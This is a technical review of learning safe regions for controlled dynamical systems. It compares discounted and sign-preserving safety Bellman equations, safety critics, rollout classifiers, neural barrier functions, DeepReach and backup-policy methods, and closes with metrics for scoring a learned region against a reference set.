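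Learning algorithms of this kind start from a guess and update it repeatedly. They rely on the update being a *contraction*, which means that if two guesses differ by at most e at every state, their updated versions differ by at most γe, for some fixed γ below 1. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, a guess that the update leaves unchanged, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess.

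The undiscounted update, V(x) ← min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) }, is not a contraction. It leaves each false solution from section 2 (any constant below the smallest margin) unchanged, so the difference between two of them doesn't shrink. A grid solver avoids these solutions by starting from ℓ. A neural network starts from random weights. Even if a designer first fits it to ℓ, later errors can push its values too low.

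Once that happens, the update may never raise them again. For the double integrator at rest in the middle of the larger box, the true safety value is 5. Suppose a network outputs −1 everywhere. The best successor then has value −1, so the update takes the minimum of 5 and −1, which is −1, and changes nothing. A programmer monitoring the network's error in satisfying the equation would see zero.

### The discounted safety equation

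Fisac and colleagues made the update a contraction by discounting it. One can read their γ as the probability that the run continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ it ends now, and the score is the present margin. Otherwise the usual rule applies:

V_γ(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V_γ(f(x, u)) }.

If the values at the successors change by at most e, the maximum and minimum also change by at most e, so the right-hand side changes by at most γe. In the example of the point at rest, k updates now turn the wrong value −1 into 5 − 6γ^k. With γ = 0.99, this value becomes positive after 19 updates.

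To learn from transitions, the agent stores a value Q(x, u) for each state and control, and after each transition moves it a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [ (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) } − Q(x, u) ].

This is Q-learning with a different target, and it doesn't use f. With finitely many states and controls, it converges with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every state-control pair and lowers α at a suitable rate. Hsu and colleagues prove convergence for the reach-avoid version with the same contraction argument.

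However, the solution is no longer the safety value V. Since V never exceeds ℓ, inserting it into the right-hand side gives (1 − γ)ℓ + γV ≥ V. A higher input never gives a lower output, so repeating the update never lowers the result, and in the limit V_γ ≥ V. Every safe state therefore keeps a value of zero or more, and *the exact discounted solution makes only false-safe errors*. Its safe region always lies between S* and the constraint set K. At γ = 0 the region equals K, the naive classifier that ignores braking, and it shrinks towards S* as γ approaches 1.

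To see the size of the error, take a state whose margin will be 1 until an unavoidable failure at step N, when it drops to −0.2. The safety value is −0.2 for every N. Working backwards from the failure, the discounted value is

V_γ = 1 − 1.2 γ^N.

With γ = 0.99, this is positive from N = 19 onwards, so the exact solution labels the state safe if the crash is 19 or more steps away. With γ = 0.9999, the wrong label appears only from N = 1,824. But the same change slows learning. The point at rest with the wrong value −1 now needs 1,824 updates to recover instead of 19. (The counts match because both calculations ask when γ^N falls below 5/6.)

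These numbers count simulator steps, so the time they cover depends on the step size. For example, 19 steps last 1.9 seconds with a step of 0.1 seconds, but 0.19 seconds with a step of 0.01 seconds. A reader can tell little about accuracy from γ unless the paper also gives the time step.

The region is also no longer control invariant. The discounted solution labels the state 19 steps before the crash safe, but every control from there leads to a state 18 steps before the crash, which it labels unsafe. A filter that relies on these labels would therefore detect one step too late that no safe control exists.

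In the forward-Euler simulator of the double integrator, with steps of 0.1 seconds, a point moving right at speed 2 is safe up to position 0.9. The discounted equation with γ = 0.99 puts the boundary at about 1.41, which leaves a false-safe band about 0.51 wide. With γ = 0.9999, the band narrows to about 0.005, well under one cell of a 501-point grid.

A severe failure has to be further in the future than a slight one before discounting hides it. If the margin is m until it drops to −d, the wrong label appears once N reaches ln(1 + d/m) / ln(1/γ). A designer can therefore reduce the bias by capping the margin at a small positive number. This leaves K and S* unchanged because they depend only on the margin's sign. In the example, capping the margin at 0.1 moves the first wrong label from step 19 to step 110. The drawback is that all safe values then lie between 0 and 0.1, where a network's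 errors matter more.

Another common correction is to raise the threshold, so that a state counts as safe only when V_γ is at least some η > 0. With η = 0.5, the first wrong label moves to step 88. This also discards truly safe states that pass close to the limit. No η below 1 catches every crash in the example, because V_γ approaches 1 as N grows. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, object that there is no straightforward rule for choosing η from γ.

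### Discounting the reach-avoid problem

Hsu and colleagues apply the same idea to reaching a target. If the run ends now, it succeeds only if the state is already in the target, so the score is the smaller of r(x) and ℓ(x):

V_γ(x) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(x), r(x) } + γ min{ ℓ(x), max{ r(x), max over u of V_γ(f(x, u)) } }.

The contraction argument is unchanged, but the error has the opposite sign. The true value V_RA is at least min{ℓ, r} because stopping now is always an option, so inserting V_RA into the right-hand side gives at most V_RA. Repeated updates lower the result further, so V_γ ≤ V_RA and all errors in the exact solution are false-unsafe.

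Ending a run early leaves out any later crash or arrival at the target, so a state that leads to a crash can look safe, and a state that leads to the target can look like a failure. Suppose the system is never in danger, r is −1 until step N, and then the system arrives in the target with r = 0.2. The discounted value is −1 + 1.2γ^N. With γ = 0.99, this is negative for every start that needs more than 18 steps to arrive, so those starts are classified as failures even though they reach the target.

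The regions for larger γ contain those for smaller γ. Hsu and colleagues prove that they grow to fill the whole reach-avoid set as γ approaches 1, provided that the set has an interior and the value isn't flat along its boundary. These conditions matter when the equation is used to learn a maximal safe set with errors only on the cautious side. For the double integrator, the maximal safe set equals the reach-avoid set for the target "at rest within the position limits" (Section 1). This target has no thickness, since any nonzero speed is outside it, so r is never above zero. Every state outside the target then has a negative discounted value for every γ below 1, and the learned region is just the target. A target with some depth, such as a region around rest in which a known controller is safe, avoids this.

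The guarantee covers the exact solution. Hsu and colleagues' neural networks made errors in both directions, including the dangerous one.

### Raising γ during training

Raising γ brings the learned region closer to the correct one but slows learning. The usual compromise is to start with a small γ, which quickly gives a wrong region, and raise it during training so that each stage starts near the previous stage's solution. In one schedule, Hsu and colleagues start γ at 0.8 and halve its distance to 1 after every twentieth of the training run, up to a limit of 0.999999. At that limit, the wrong label in the crash example does not appear until about step 182,000. When they started at 0.99 instead, learning became extremely slow and the network did not learn the value function well.

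The contraction explains part of this. Halving an initial error takes 4 updates at γ = 0.8, 69 at 0.99 and 6,932 at 0.9999. Raising γ in stages leaves only small errors by the time corrections become slow. But any large error the network makes late in training, for example at states the agent has just begun to visit, persists for thousands of updates.

### Learning only yes or no

Castellano and colleagues keep the undiscounted equation and change what it computes. They replace the margin with a function i(x) that is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, and learn b(x, u), which is 1 if taking control u in state x makes failure unavoidable:

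b(x, u) = i(x) + (1 − i(x)) · min over u′ of b(x′, u′).

A state-control pair is unsafe if the state has already failed or if every control at the next state is unsafe. This update is not a contraction either, and it has several solutions. The solution b = 1 everywhere is spurious. It labels every pair unsafe and is the binary version of the constant solutions below the smallest margin. Castellano and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems with finitely many controls, every other solution defines a control-invariant set with no failure states.

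An exact solution of this equation never produces a false-safe label. If it labels a state safe, some control there has b = 0. By the equation, that state is outside the failure set, and the control leads to a state that also has a control with b = 0. The system can therefore keep choosing such controls and stay outside the failure set forever.

The equation can have solutions that label safe states unsafe. Castellano and colleagues call the sets maximal, meaning that the system cannot get from a state labelled unsafe into the set without failing first. For a robot in a building with two rooms and no door between them, a solution that labels one room correctly and all of the other room unsafe satisfies the equation at every state. Its set is maximal in their sense but may cover only half of S*.

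Their algorithm avoids the spurious solution by starting from states the designer already knows are safe, such as those near a pendulum's upright balance point. It runs episodes, choosing at random among the controls the network currently labels safe, and uses the right-hand side of the equation to compute a label for each stored transition. It then trains the network until the network reproduces every label in the data set, recomputes the labels, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. In the two-room building, known-safe states in one room would not help the algorithm learn which states in the other room are safe.

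The theorem requires the equation to hold at every state, but training can check it only at stored transitions. The check is also one-sided because the data set contains only known-safe examples and transitions that the equation labels unsafe, so training has no data to correct a network that wrongly rejects other safe transitions. The output is only yes or no, so it provides no margin for a designer who wants a buffer.

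### Discounts that keep the sign

In Fisac and colleagues' equation, the false-safe error comes from the blend, in which enough early steps with a positive margin outweigh a later negative one. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount each margin by its own delay and then take the minimum. They write out the case of reaching a target and note that the avoid case is analogous. In the notation used here, with one check per step, it is

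V(x) = max over controls of [ inf over t ≥ 0 of γ^t ℓ(x(t)) ],

which satisfies

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), γ max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The "inf" is a minimum that the trajectory may approach without reaching. The update is a contraction with factor γ. Multiplying a margin by γ^t, which is positive, can't change its sign, so a failure makes the value negative however late it occurs. In the crash example, the value is −0.2γ^N, which is negative for every N.

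Solanki and colleagues return to ordinary summed rewards, using the exception mentioned earlier. Their running cost h(x) is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it, and the equation for avoiding failure is

V(x) = h(x) + γ max over u of V(f(x, u)).

Any standard reinforcement learning program can solve this because h is a reward. The value is zero at states from which the agent can avoid failure and negative at the rest, again for every γ. In continuous time, the method assumes that the set to be detected is open, meaning it excludes its boundary, so that an agent that enters it spends some time there and adds a nonzero amount to the total.

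The value function's sign is exact, but it becomes hard to learn at infinite horizon. In El-Hajj and colleagues' formulation, a safe state's discounted margins are all zero or positive. If ℓ is bounded, they shrink to zero as t grows, so their infimum is exactly zero, both for a point at rest in the middle of the box and for one that will stop just short of the wall. The value function is therefore zero over the whole maximal safe set and slopes down outside it. The running cost gives the same flat region, even at finite horizons.

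A threshold at zero then sits exactly at the highest value the function takes. A network that is off by a thousandth in either direction will label safe states safe or unsafe more or less at random. The choice between < and ≤ also matters. El-Hajj and colleagues define the states that can reach the target by V < 0 in one place and by V ≤ 0 in others. At infinite horizon, V ≤ 0 would include every state, because states that never reach the target have a value of exactly zero. They do not discuss this plateau, although their learned contour for a steered car lined up well with the reference.

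In practice, the designer has to lower the threshold slightly, for instance to −0.01, which brings back false-safe labels for distant failures. The table shows the results of applying the three equations to the crash example with γ = 0.99.

| Equation | Value N steps before the crash | Wrongly safe from step N =, threshold 0 | Threshold −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | 1 − 1.2γ^N | 19 | 18 |
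| El-Hajj and colleagues | −0.2γ^N | never | 299 |
| Solanki and colleagues, h = −0.2 for one step | −0.2γ^N | never | 299 |
| Solanki and colleagues, h = −0.2 from then on | −20γ^N | never | 757 |

At the same γ, the sign-keeping equations extend the usable horizon by a factor of 16 or more, if the network's values are accurate to 0.01. The running cost works best when failure is lasting, because a system that stays in the failure set keeps adding to the total. A finite horizon also helps with El-Hajj and colleagues' version. Over 100 steps with a margin that stays at 1, a safe state's value is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, which leaves room for a threshold between safe and unsafe states. The learned region then describes where the agent can avoid failure for 100 steps, rather than indefinitely.

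### Looking further ahead in each update

All the updates so far look one step ahead, so each one carries information about a crash back by only one step. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use longer pieces of trajectory. For each update, they draw a random number of steps n with probability (1 − λ)λ^(n−1), so the average is 1/(1 − λ). The target is the smallest margin over those n steps or the learned value of the state after them, whichever is lower. With probability 1 − δ^n, they leave out the learned value.

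That second random choice makes the update a contraction. Its factor is the average of δ^n, which equals (1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ). With λ and δ both at 0.99, the paper's main settings, the factor is about 0.50, compared with 0.99 for a one-step update with γ = 0.99.

The bias is also smaller. Solving the equation for the crash example with these settings gives 1 − 1.2 · 0.99^N · (1 + 0.01N), so the wrong label starts at step 73 instead of step 19. Raising λ to 0.999 with δ unchanged delays it to step 279 and cuts the contraction factor to 0.09. With the one-step equation, reducing the bias slows learning, but here a larger λ both reduces the bias and speeds up learning. Chen and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1. Their proof also shows that it approaches from above in the sign convention used here, so the remaining errors are false-safe.

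Updates that span an average of 1,000 steps need trajectories at least that long. Chen and colleagues have to truncate n at the end of each recording, which introduces a bias that they leave for future work. The observed margins also come from the policy that drove the system, so the method learns that policy's safe set, S^π. To learn S*, the target would need the best margin over all possible control sequences, but a recorded trajectory contains only one.

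### A contraction without a discount

*Contract2Reach* obtains its contraction from the way it discretizes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Where the present margin is not the minimum, the equation requires ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) = 0. The method replaces the time derivative by a difference over a step Δt and the movement term by a difference over a separate step Δs:

[ V(x, t + Δt) − V(x, t) ] / Δt + [ max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δs, t) − V(x, t) ] / Δs = 0.

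Solving for V(x, t) and putting back the margin gives

V(x, t) = min{ ℓ(x), (1 − β) V(x, t + Δt) + β max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δs, t) }, with β = Δt / (Δt + Δs).

The computation starts at the final time, where V = ℓ, and works backwards one time slice at a time, so V(·, t + Δt) is already known when it reaches time t. Only the last term contains the unknown slice, and its weight β is below 1, so each slice is the unique fixed point of a contraction. When the two steps are equal, β is one half. Under standard conditions on f and ℓ, the slices converge to the true undiscounted value as both steps shrink to zero.

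Any finite step size still leaves an error. In the crash example, the equation behaves like a random clock. At each tick, the system moves one step towards the crash with probability β, and otherwise one time slice passes. With equal steps of 0.1 seconds and a crash 10 seconds away, the value turns negative only when the horizon is about 11.5 seconds, although 10 should be enough. With steps of 0.01 seconds, 10.4 seconds is enough. The error therefore affects failures near the end of the horizon, and a longer horizon removes it for any particular failure. A discount, by contrast, pushes the value of a distant failure in the wrong direction however long the horizon is.

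The blur can also cause false-unsafe labels when a severe crash lies just beyond the horizon. To limit false-safe labels, *Contract2Reach* computes a second estimate by simulating its current policy forward for several slices, and trains on the lower of the two. A simulated policy can't do better than the best policy, so this second estimate errs low if the later slices are accurate. The method requires the dynamics f, so it suits a designer who has a simulator and too many state variables for a grid, but not an agent that has only recorded transitions.

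### What a neural network does to the guarantees

The proofs above assume that each update is exact. A network only approximates it, and the contraction factor determines how far the errors build up. If every fit is wrong by at most ε at every state, each update multiplies the old error by γ and adds up to ε, so the total can reach ε/(1 − γ). That is 100ε for γ = 0.99 and 10,000ε for γ = 0.9999. For Chen and colleagues' main settings it is about 2ε. For *Contract2Reach* with equal steps it is 2ε per slice, but the error in each slice carries over to the one before it, so 100 slices can accumulate 200ε. These are worst cases, and typical errors partly cancel. Still, the bounds suggest that raising γ to 0.9999 may replace a known bias with an unknown error of similar size.

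These bounds also assume more than training guarantees. A contraction shrinks the largest error over all states, whereas regression reduces the average squared error over the sampled states. El-Hajj and colleagues point out that alternating between the exact update and a regression step may not be a contraction, even when the update alone is. They leave open whether their own training procedure converges. Hsu and colleagues note that deep Q-learning lacks the convergence guarantee of tabular Q-learning. A trained network may therefore not err in the direction the equation predicts, and comparing it with a reference set tests whether it does.

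## Which set does each kind of learned safe region approximate?

A network that learns one policy's safe set perfectly can still miss much of the maximal safe set. For the double-integrator policy in Section 1, which brakes at 0.25 instead of the full 0.5, the network would miss 29% of the maximal safe set, and more training on the same policy's data would not change that.

The right reference set therefore depends on what the training data measure, how the network's output becomes a label, and which set perfect learning would produce.

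### Safety critics

A *safety critic* is a network that estimates a score for a policy's future failures. It is trained on a cost of 1 at every step in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. Yang and colleagues describe two such scores for deterministic systems. The first is the discounted sum of all future costs. The second counts only the first failure and equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the policy first fails. In a random system, the average of γ^N over possible futures is a discounted probability of failure. A state counts as safe when its score is at most a threshold ε.

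With ε = 0, a perfect critic gives the policy's safe set S^π, because any future failure makes the score positive. A network rarely outputs exactly zero, so in practice ε has to be positive, and failures far enough ahead then stop counting. In a deterministic system, γ^N ≤ ε when

N ≥ ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the perfect critic labels a state safe if the policy can run for 229 steps without failing.

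The table applies this to the double integrator, simulated using forward Euler with 0.1-second steps and a policy that brakes fully. At a rightward speed of 2, the correct boundary is at position 0.9, and every starting position beyond it leads to failure within 40 steps.

| γ | ε | Labelled safe if failure is at least this many steps away | Boundary at speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 230 | 0.90 |
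| 0.9 | 0.01 | 44 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 22 | 1.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 12 | 3.08 |

The first two rows have no error because no failure from this speed takes longer than 40 steps. In the last row, the critic accepts a point less than two units from the wall, although stopping requires about four units.

The same threshold excludes more states when applied to the summed cost. If the system stays in the failure set once it has entered, the sum is γ^N/(1 − γ), which is 100 times larger than γ^N when γ = 0.99. A threshold of 0.1 then excludes states that fail within 687 steps, instead of 229. In random systems, the score also combines the likelihood of failure with the delay before it. A 10% chance of failing at the next step scores 0.099, almost the same as a certain failure 230 steps away. A paper that reports only ε therefore doesn't define the target set.

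These scores describe the policy the critic evaluates. Yang and colleagues also give versions that take the lowest score over all controls. At ε = 0, these versions recover the maximal safe set S*.

### Safety values of the current policy

The safety value has the same two versions. For a fixed policy, its recursion becomes

V^π(x) = min{ ℓ(x), V^π(f(x, π(x))) }.

In their survey, Ganai and colleagues describe the learned values as belonging to a particular control policy. A policy's safe set changes while it is training, so the reference set has to come from the same checkpoint as the network.

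Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train a safety critic of this kind together with the policy it evaluates. Their critic Y(x, u) is the discounted safety value of taking control u and then following the current policy. A second function, the joint value Q, combines safety with the task reward, written here as R(x, u). Without disturbances or randomness, its equation is

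Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) min{ R(x, u), ℓ(x) } + γ min{ R(x, u) + max over u′ of Q(x′, u′), Y(x, u) }.

The last term caps the return at the safety value, so a control that leads to failure scores badly however much reward it would earn. The policy picks the control with the highest Q. Y learns faster than Q so it can keep up with the changing policy.

The maximum in this equation applies to Q, while Y is computed from the controls the policy chooses, so the region where Y is zero or positive is the policy's safe set, apart from the effect of discounting. For finitely many states and controls, Rao and colleagues prove that the policy can keep the system safe from every state in S*, which makes its safe set equal to S*. The proof assumes that learning begins close to a function that already ranks safe controls above unsafe ones, that the critic gives unsafe controls clearly negative values, and that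 the safety margin is large relative to the reward. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for neural networks.

The neural version had almost no violations in 11 simulated control tasks, with an average cost of at most 0.03 on each task. This shows that the policy was almost always safe from the sampled starting states, but it does not measure how much of S* the policy's safe set covers.

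Running a grid solver twice can distinguish a weak policy from an inaccurate critic. The first run maximizes over controls and gives S*. The second uses the trained policy's control instead and gives S^π. States in S* but outside S^π are those the policy fails to keep safe, and any difference between S^π and the critic's region is error in the critic.

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trains a critic whose update looks for the best control, so its target is S*. The paper tests the critic by simulating its own policy from each starting state and counting the state as safe only if that policy never fails. On the double integrator, a perfect critic for S* paired with the policy that brakes at 0.25 would have a *false-safe rate* of 29% under this protocol, meaning that 29% of the states it labels safe would count as unsafe. The protocol does not show whether the critic has learned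 S*, but it is still useful because it shows whether users can trust the label when the tested policy is in control.

The search for the best control is also approximate. Li and colleagues try one control sampled from the policy and several random variations on it. If the variations are few or close together, the update may miss a control that would keep the system safe, which moves the learned region from S* towards S^π.

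### Classifiers trained on rollouts

A classifier can learn S^π without a recursion. The designer runs the policy from many starting states, labels every visited state by whether the run later failed, and trains a network to predict the labels. If the network learns perfectly, it gives the policy's safe set for runs of the length used in training.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses rollouts to monitor a robot arm that learned to pick up objects by imitating human demonstrations. Successful demonstrations give little information about where the policy starts to fail, so Ahmed and Begum built a simulated copy of the scene from 100 photographs and ran the policy about 500 times per task, with displaced objects and noise. About 40% of the runs failed.

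One method scores each moment on whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training images, and how well the gripper is placed to grasp the object. A small network combines the scores into a margin h. The label for a recorded state and control is the smallest h from that moment to the end of the run. A second network learns to predict this label, and a state and control count as safe if the prediction is nonnegative.

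Ahmed and Begum call the resulting region the "Control Invariant Set for the policy", and later prefer the term "empirical safe set". An exact S^π is control-invariant, since π itself keeps the system inside it, but it need not be the largest such set. Their results suggest that it is much smaller than the largest. In simulation, the policy alone completed the candy-picking task in 20% of 200 runs. It succeeded in all 200 runs of a second batch when a filter adjusted rejected controls until the network accepted them. So for most starts where the policy alone fails, other controls can still complete the task.

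A policy combined with a filter has its own safe set, and this is the relevant set once the filter is running. Fresh rollouts without the filter test whether the network correctly predicts where the original policy is safe, while rollouts with the filter test the deployed system.

On held-out data, Ahmed and Begum report a false-safe rate of 0.84% and a false-unsafe rate of 1.58%. The labels come from rollouts of the same policy, so they are an appropriate reference for the target set. In a separate comparison, however, the margin h alone, without look-ahead, detected unsafe states about as well as the prediction did. One likely reason is that h was also trained on the outcomes of whole runs. The prediction was much better than h on states that looked fine but preceded a failure.

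How the runs are generated can bias the labels in either direction. Noise can cause a failure that the undisturbed policy would have avoided, which gives the earlier states of that run false-unsafe labels. Cutting a run off with a timer can produce false-safe labels, because the data omit any failure that would have followed. The simulator can also overestimate safety. Ahmed and Begum saw real grasps fail after their simulated copy had predicted success, and they suspect that the region is slightly too large near contact.

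### Regions learned from logged data

*Offline* methods learn from a fixed log of transitions and never run the policy on the real system. The log may come from people or an older controller rather than the policy of interest, so these methods usually aim for S*.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the discounted safety equation from Section 3. That equation takes a maximum over controls, but an offline log contains only some of the controls available at each state, and the network's estimates for the others can be badly wrong. The paper replaces the maximum with an *expectile*, a kind of average that gives more weight to errors on one side. With the sign used here, V(x) is the number m that minimizes the average of w · (Q − m)² over the logged controls, where w is τ when Q is above m and 1 − τ when Q is below m.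 At τ = 0.5, V(x) is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest Q among the logged controls.

The expectile can label a safe state unsafe if safe controls were rarely chosen there. If each control logged at a state has a value of 1 (safe) or −1 (leads to failure), the expectile is positive only when more than a fraction 1 − τ of those controls are safe. With τ = 0.9 and one safe control in 20, the expectile is −0.36, so the state is wrongly labeled unsafe. If the log contains no safe control for that state, the label is wrong for every τ.

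Xue and colleagues are mainly concerned with the opposite error. If an operator stops a robot just before every collision, every logged state satisfies the constraint. The recursion then has no negative margin to carry back to earlier states, so it labels every logged state safe. The learned region is the logged part of the constraint set K, including states from which the robot would have crashed without the operator.

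They generate the missing failures by training several models of the dynamics on the log and simulating from logged states. A large language model writes a cost function from a text description of the constraint, with instructions to be stricter than the description. The update then uses the most pessimistic of the dynamics models' predictions. If the true next state is always among those predictions, and every doomed state fails within a fixed number of steps, the exact solution labels all doomed states unsafe once γ is close enough to 1.

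The stricter cost function counts states near a failure as failures, so the method's target is the maximal safe set of a smaller constraint set. Comparing the learned region with S* for the original constraint would count this deliberate buffer as a learning error, so the grid solver should use the same stricter cost function.

### Neural barrier functions

A *control barrier function* proves that a set is control-invariant. In a simple form, with the sign used here, a function B must satisfy two conditions:

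B(x) < 0 at every state in the failure set;

at every state, some control u gives B(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − κ) B(x), for a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

If B(x) ≥ 0, the second condition ensures that some control keeps B ≥ 0 at the next step. The states with B ≥ 0 therefore form a control-invariant set inside K, and this set lies inside S*. A neural barrier function is a network trained to meet these conditions, usually by penalizing violations at sampled states.

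Many functions meet both conditions, so perfect training does not determine a single set. For example, Yang and colleagues describe the *safety index*, which adds a multiple of the margin's rate of change to the margin itself. For the right-hand wall of the double integrator, this gives

B = 5 − p − kv.

Adding the mirror-image condition for the left-hand wall gives a region with an area of 100/k. On its edge, full braking changes B at a rate of k/2 − v, so braking can keep the system inside only if no state on the edge has a speed above k/2. The highest speed on the edge is 10/k, so k must be at least √20, or about 4.47. The largest valid region of this form therefore has an area of 22.4, which is 53% of the area of S*. This region is a correct certificate, but it would score badly on coverage.

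Checking a barrier function therefore requires testing whether its region lies inside K and is control-invariant, which can be done without S*. It also requires measuring how much of S* the region covers.

In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) trained neural barrier functions as a baseline for their own method. One test system was a drone that moves only vertically and must stay between the ground and a three-metre ceiling. At the highest thrust setting, it can accelerate upward at 2.2 m/s² and downward at 21.8 m/s². S* fills 58.7% of the sampled range of heights and speeds, according to a stopping-distance calculation like the one in Section 1. The barrier network's region filled 31.28%, so it covered little more than half of S* at best. For a model race car, the learned region overlapped heavily with states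 in which the car was already off the track. This violates the first condition, so the network had not learned a valid barrier function.

### Networks trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

*DeepReach* trains a network V(x, t) directly on the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality from Section 2. The training program picks random states and times, inserts the network's value and slopes into the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the *residual*, the amount by which the result differs from zero. It needs the dynamics f but no rollouts. In the version that Feng and colleagues tested, the network has the form

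V(x, t) = ℓ(x) + (T − t) · O(x, t),

where O is the trained part, so V equals ℓ at the final time T whatever the network learns. A state is safe if V(x, 0) is positive.

A perfect network would learn the set of states from which the system can avoid failure for T seconds. This set contains S* and can be much larger. In Feng and colleagues' drone problem, T is 1.2 seconds and the thrust setting is a third state variable, ranging from 0 to 12. At settings below 9.8, the drone cannot hover and must eventually hit the ground, but from some states this takes longer than 1.2 seconds. In their grid solution, 26.22% of the state space is safe for 1.2 seconds, while the stopping-distance calculation gives about 9% for the states that can stay safe forever. A perfect network would therefore label almost three times as many states safe as S* contains, so the appropriate reference is a grid solution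 with the same T.

DeepReach did not come close to that reference on the drone, with a mean squared error of 7.81 and a safe region that was far too large. Feng and colleagues call the solution non-physical and blame the weak training signal from the residual. Kinks may contribute, because randomly chosen points almost never land on one, so a wrong solution like the zigzags in Section 2 can have a residual close to zero. On the race car, the network stayed at V = ℓ throughout training, so its safe region was K, which includes every state on the track, even those where the car is heading towards the edge at full speed.

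Feng and colleagues' own method adds approximate values as labels. For each sampled state, a form of model predictive control simulates 100 random variations on a control sequence, keeps the best one and repeats this ten times. The label is the worst margin along the final trajectory. Because the simulated system can follow that trajectory, the label cannot exceed the simulator's true value, and any search error makes it too low. The labels therefore correct a network that is too optimistic. Training then reduces the residual and the label error together, starting with short horizons and extending them to T. As the horizon grows, the partly trained network helps generate better labels. A final stage penalizes false-safe errors 100 times more heavily.

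With labels from only 300 starting states, the mean squared error on the drone fell from 7.81 to 0.009. A network trained on about ten million labels without the equation had an error of 0.41, so training with the equation still greatly reduces the error. On a 40-variable system that splits into small parts with known solutions, the guided method recovered 97.14% of the reference set's volume, compared with 38.21% for DeepReach.

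Feng and colleagues also report a *verified* region for each network. They raise the threshold on V until a statistical test indicates with very high confidence that at most 0.1% of the remaining states are unsafe. The test uses the controls that the network recommends, so a small verified region can result from a poor policy or an inaccurate value. Its volume therefore does not directly measure how well V matches the grid solution. On the drone, the guided method's verified region filled 24.62% of the state space, and those of DeepReach and the label-only network were empty.

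### Sets defined by a backup policy

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* presents PS2-RL, which labels states by simulation instead of with a network. The designer first proves that a simple controller can keep the system inside a small *base set* around an equilibrium. A network then learns a *backup policy* that steers the system into the base set from elsewhere. A state is in the safe region if, in a simulation of the backup policy from that state, the system stays inside K and is in the base set after T seconds.

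During training, the backup policy receives a score of β^N, with β below 1, if it reaches the base set safely in N steps and 0 if it does not, so faster safe arrivals score higher. A second network learns the task. At every step, the program simulates the backup policy, calculates how changing the current control would affect the simulated margins, and replaces the task network's control with the closest one that still lets the backup policy reach the base set safely.

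Because the base set is control-invariant, this region always lies inside S* (Section 1). If the network learned poorly, the simulations reach the base set from fewer states, so the region shrinks but still contains no unsafe states. False-safe labels can arise only if the simulation is wrong, for example because the dynamics model is inaccurate or the time steps are too coarse to catch a brief violation.

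The measured share of recoverable states depends considerably on the quality of the backup policy. For a steered vehicle that had to stay in its lane, the share was 23% under a hand-designed policy and 33% under the learned policy. For a quadrotor close to a height limit, the share rose from 35.5% to 69.3%.

A longer horizon T also enlarges the region, so the gap between the learned region and S* reflects both the deadline and the backup policy. Comparing the learned region with the reach-avoid set for the same base set and T separates these effects. Any states in the reach-avoid set that the learned region leaves out are missing because of the backup policy. The rest of the gap to S* comes from the deadline and the choice of base set.

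### Choosing the reference

In the table, the expected errors are relative to the set in the third column.

| Method | Target set if learning is perfect | Fitting reference | Expected direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety critic with threshold ε | States from which π does not fail for about ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ) steps | S^π, from rollouts or a grid solver that follows π | False-safe for distant failures |
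| Safety value of the current policy, as in Rao and colleagues | S^π | S^π for the same checkpoint | False-safe, from discounting |
| Safety value with the best control, as in Li and colleagues | S* | Grid solution for S* | False-safe from discounting, false-unsafe if the search misses safe controls |
| Rollout classifier, as in Ahmed and Begum | S^π for runs of the same length | New rollouts of the same policy | False-safe if runs are cut short or the simulator is optimistic, false-unsafe from added noise |
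| Offline method, as in Xue and colleagues | S* for the cost function used, if the data include the necessary controls | Grid solution with the same cost function | False-safe if the data contain no failures, false-unsafe if safe controls are rare |
| Neural barrier function | Some control-invariant subset of K | An invariance check, then S* for coverage | False-unsafe if the conditions hold everywhere, otherwise either |
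| DeepReach | States that can avoid failure for T seconds | Grid solution with the same T | Either, and strongly false-safe in Feng and colleagues' drone test |
| DeepReach with model predictive control | The same | The same | Either, but the added labels lean false-unsafe |
| Learned backup policy (PS2-RL) | States from which the fastest safe policy reaches the base set within T | Reach-avoid set for the same base set and T, then S* | False-unsafe |

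## How is a learned region scored against the reference?

Let Ŝ be the learned safe region, R the reference set, and X the box from which the tester draws test states. The false-safe states are those in Ŝ∖R, and the false-unsafe states are those in R∖Ŝ. Papers agree on these two sets but divide their volumes by different totals, so the same region can have different false-safe rates in different papers.

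| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False-safe, share of claimed states | vol(Ŝ∖R) / vol(Ŝ) | Chance that a state labelled safe is unsafe |
| False-safe, share of unsafe states | vol(Ŝ∖R) / vol(X∖R) | Chance that an unsafe state is labelled safe |
| False-safe, share of all states | vol(Ŝ∖R) / vol(X) | Chance that a random test state is a false-safe error |
| Coverage | vol(Ŝ∩R) / vol(R) | Share of the reference set that the region includes |
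| Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU) | vol(Ŝ∩R) / vol(Ŝ∪R) | 1 for a perfect match, 0 for disjoint sets |

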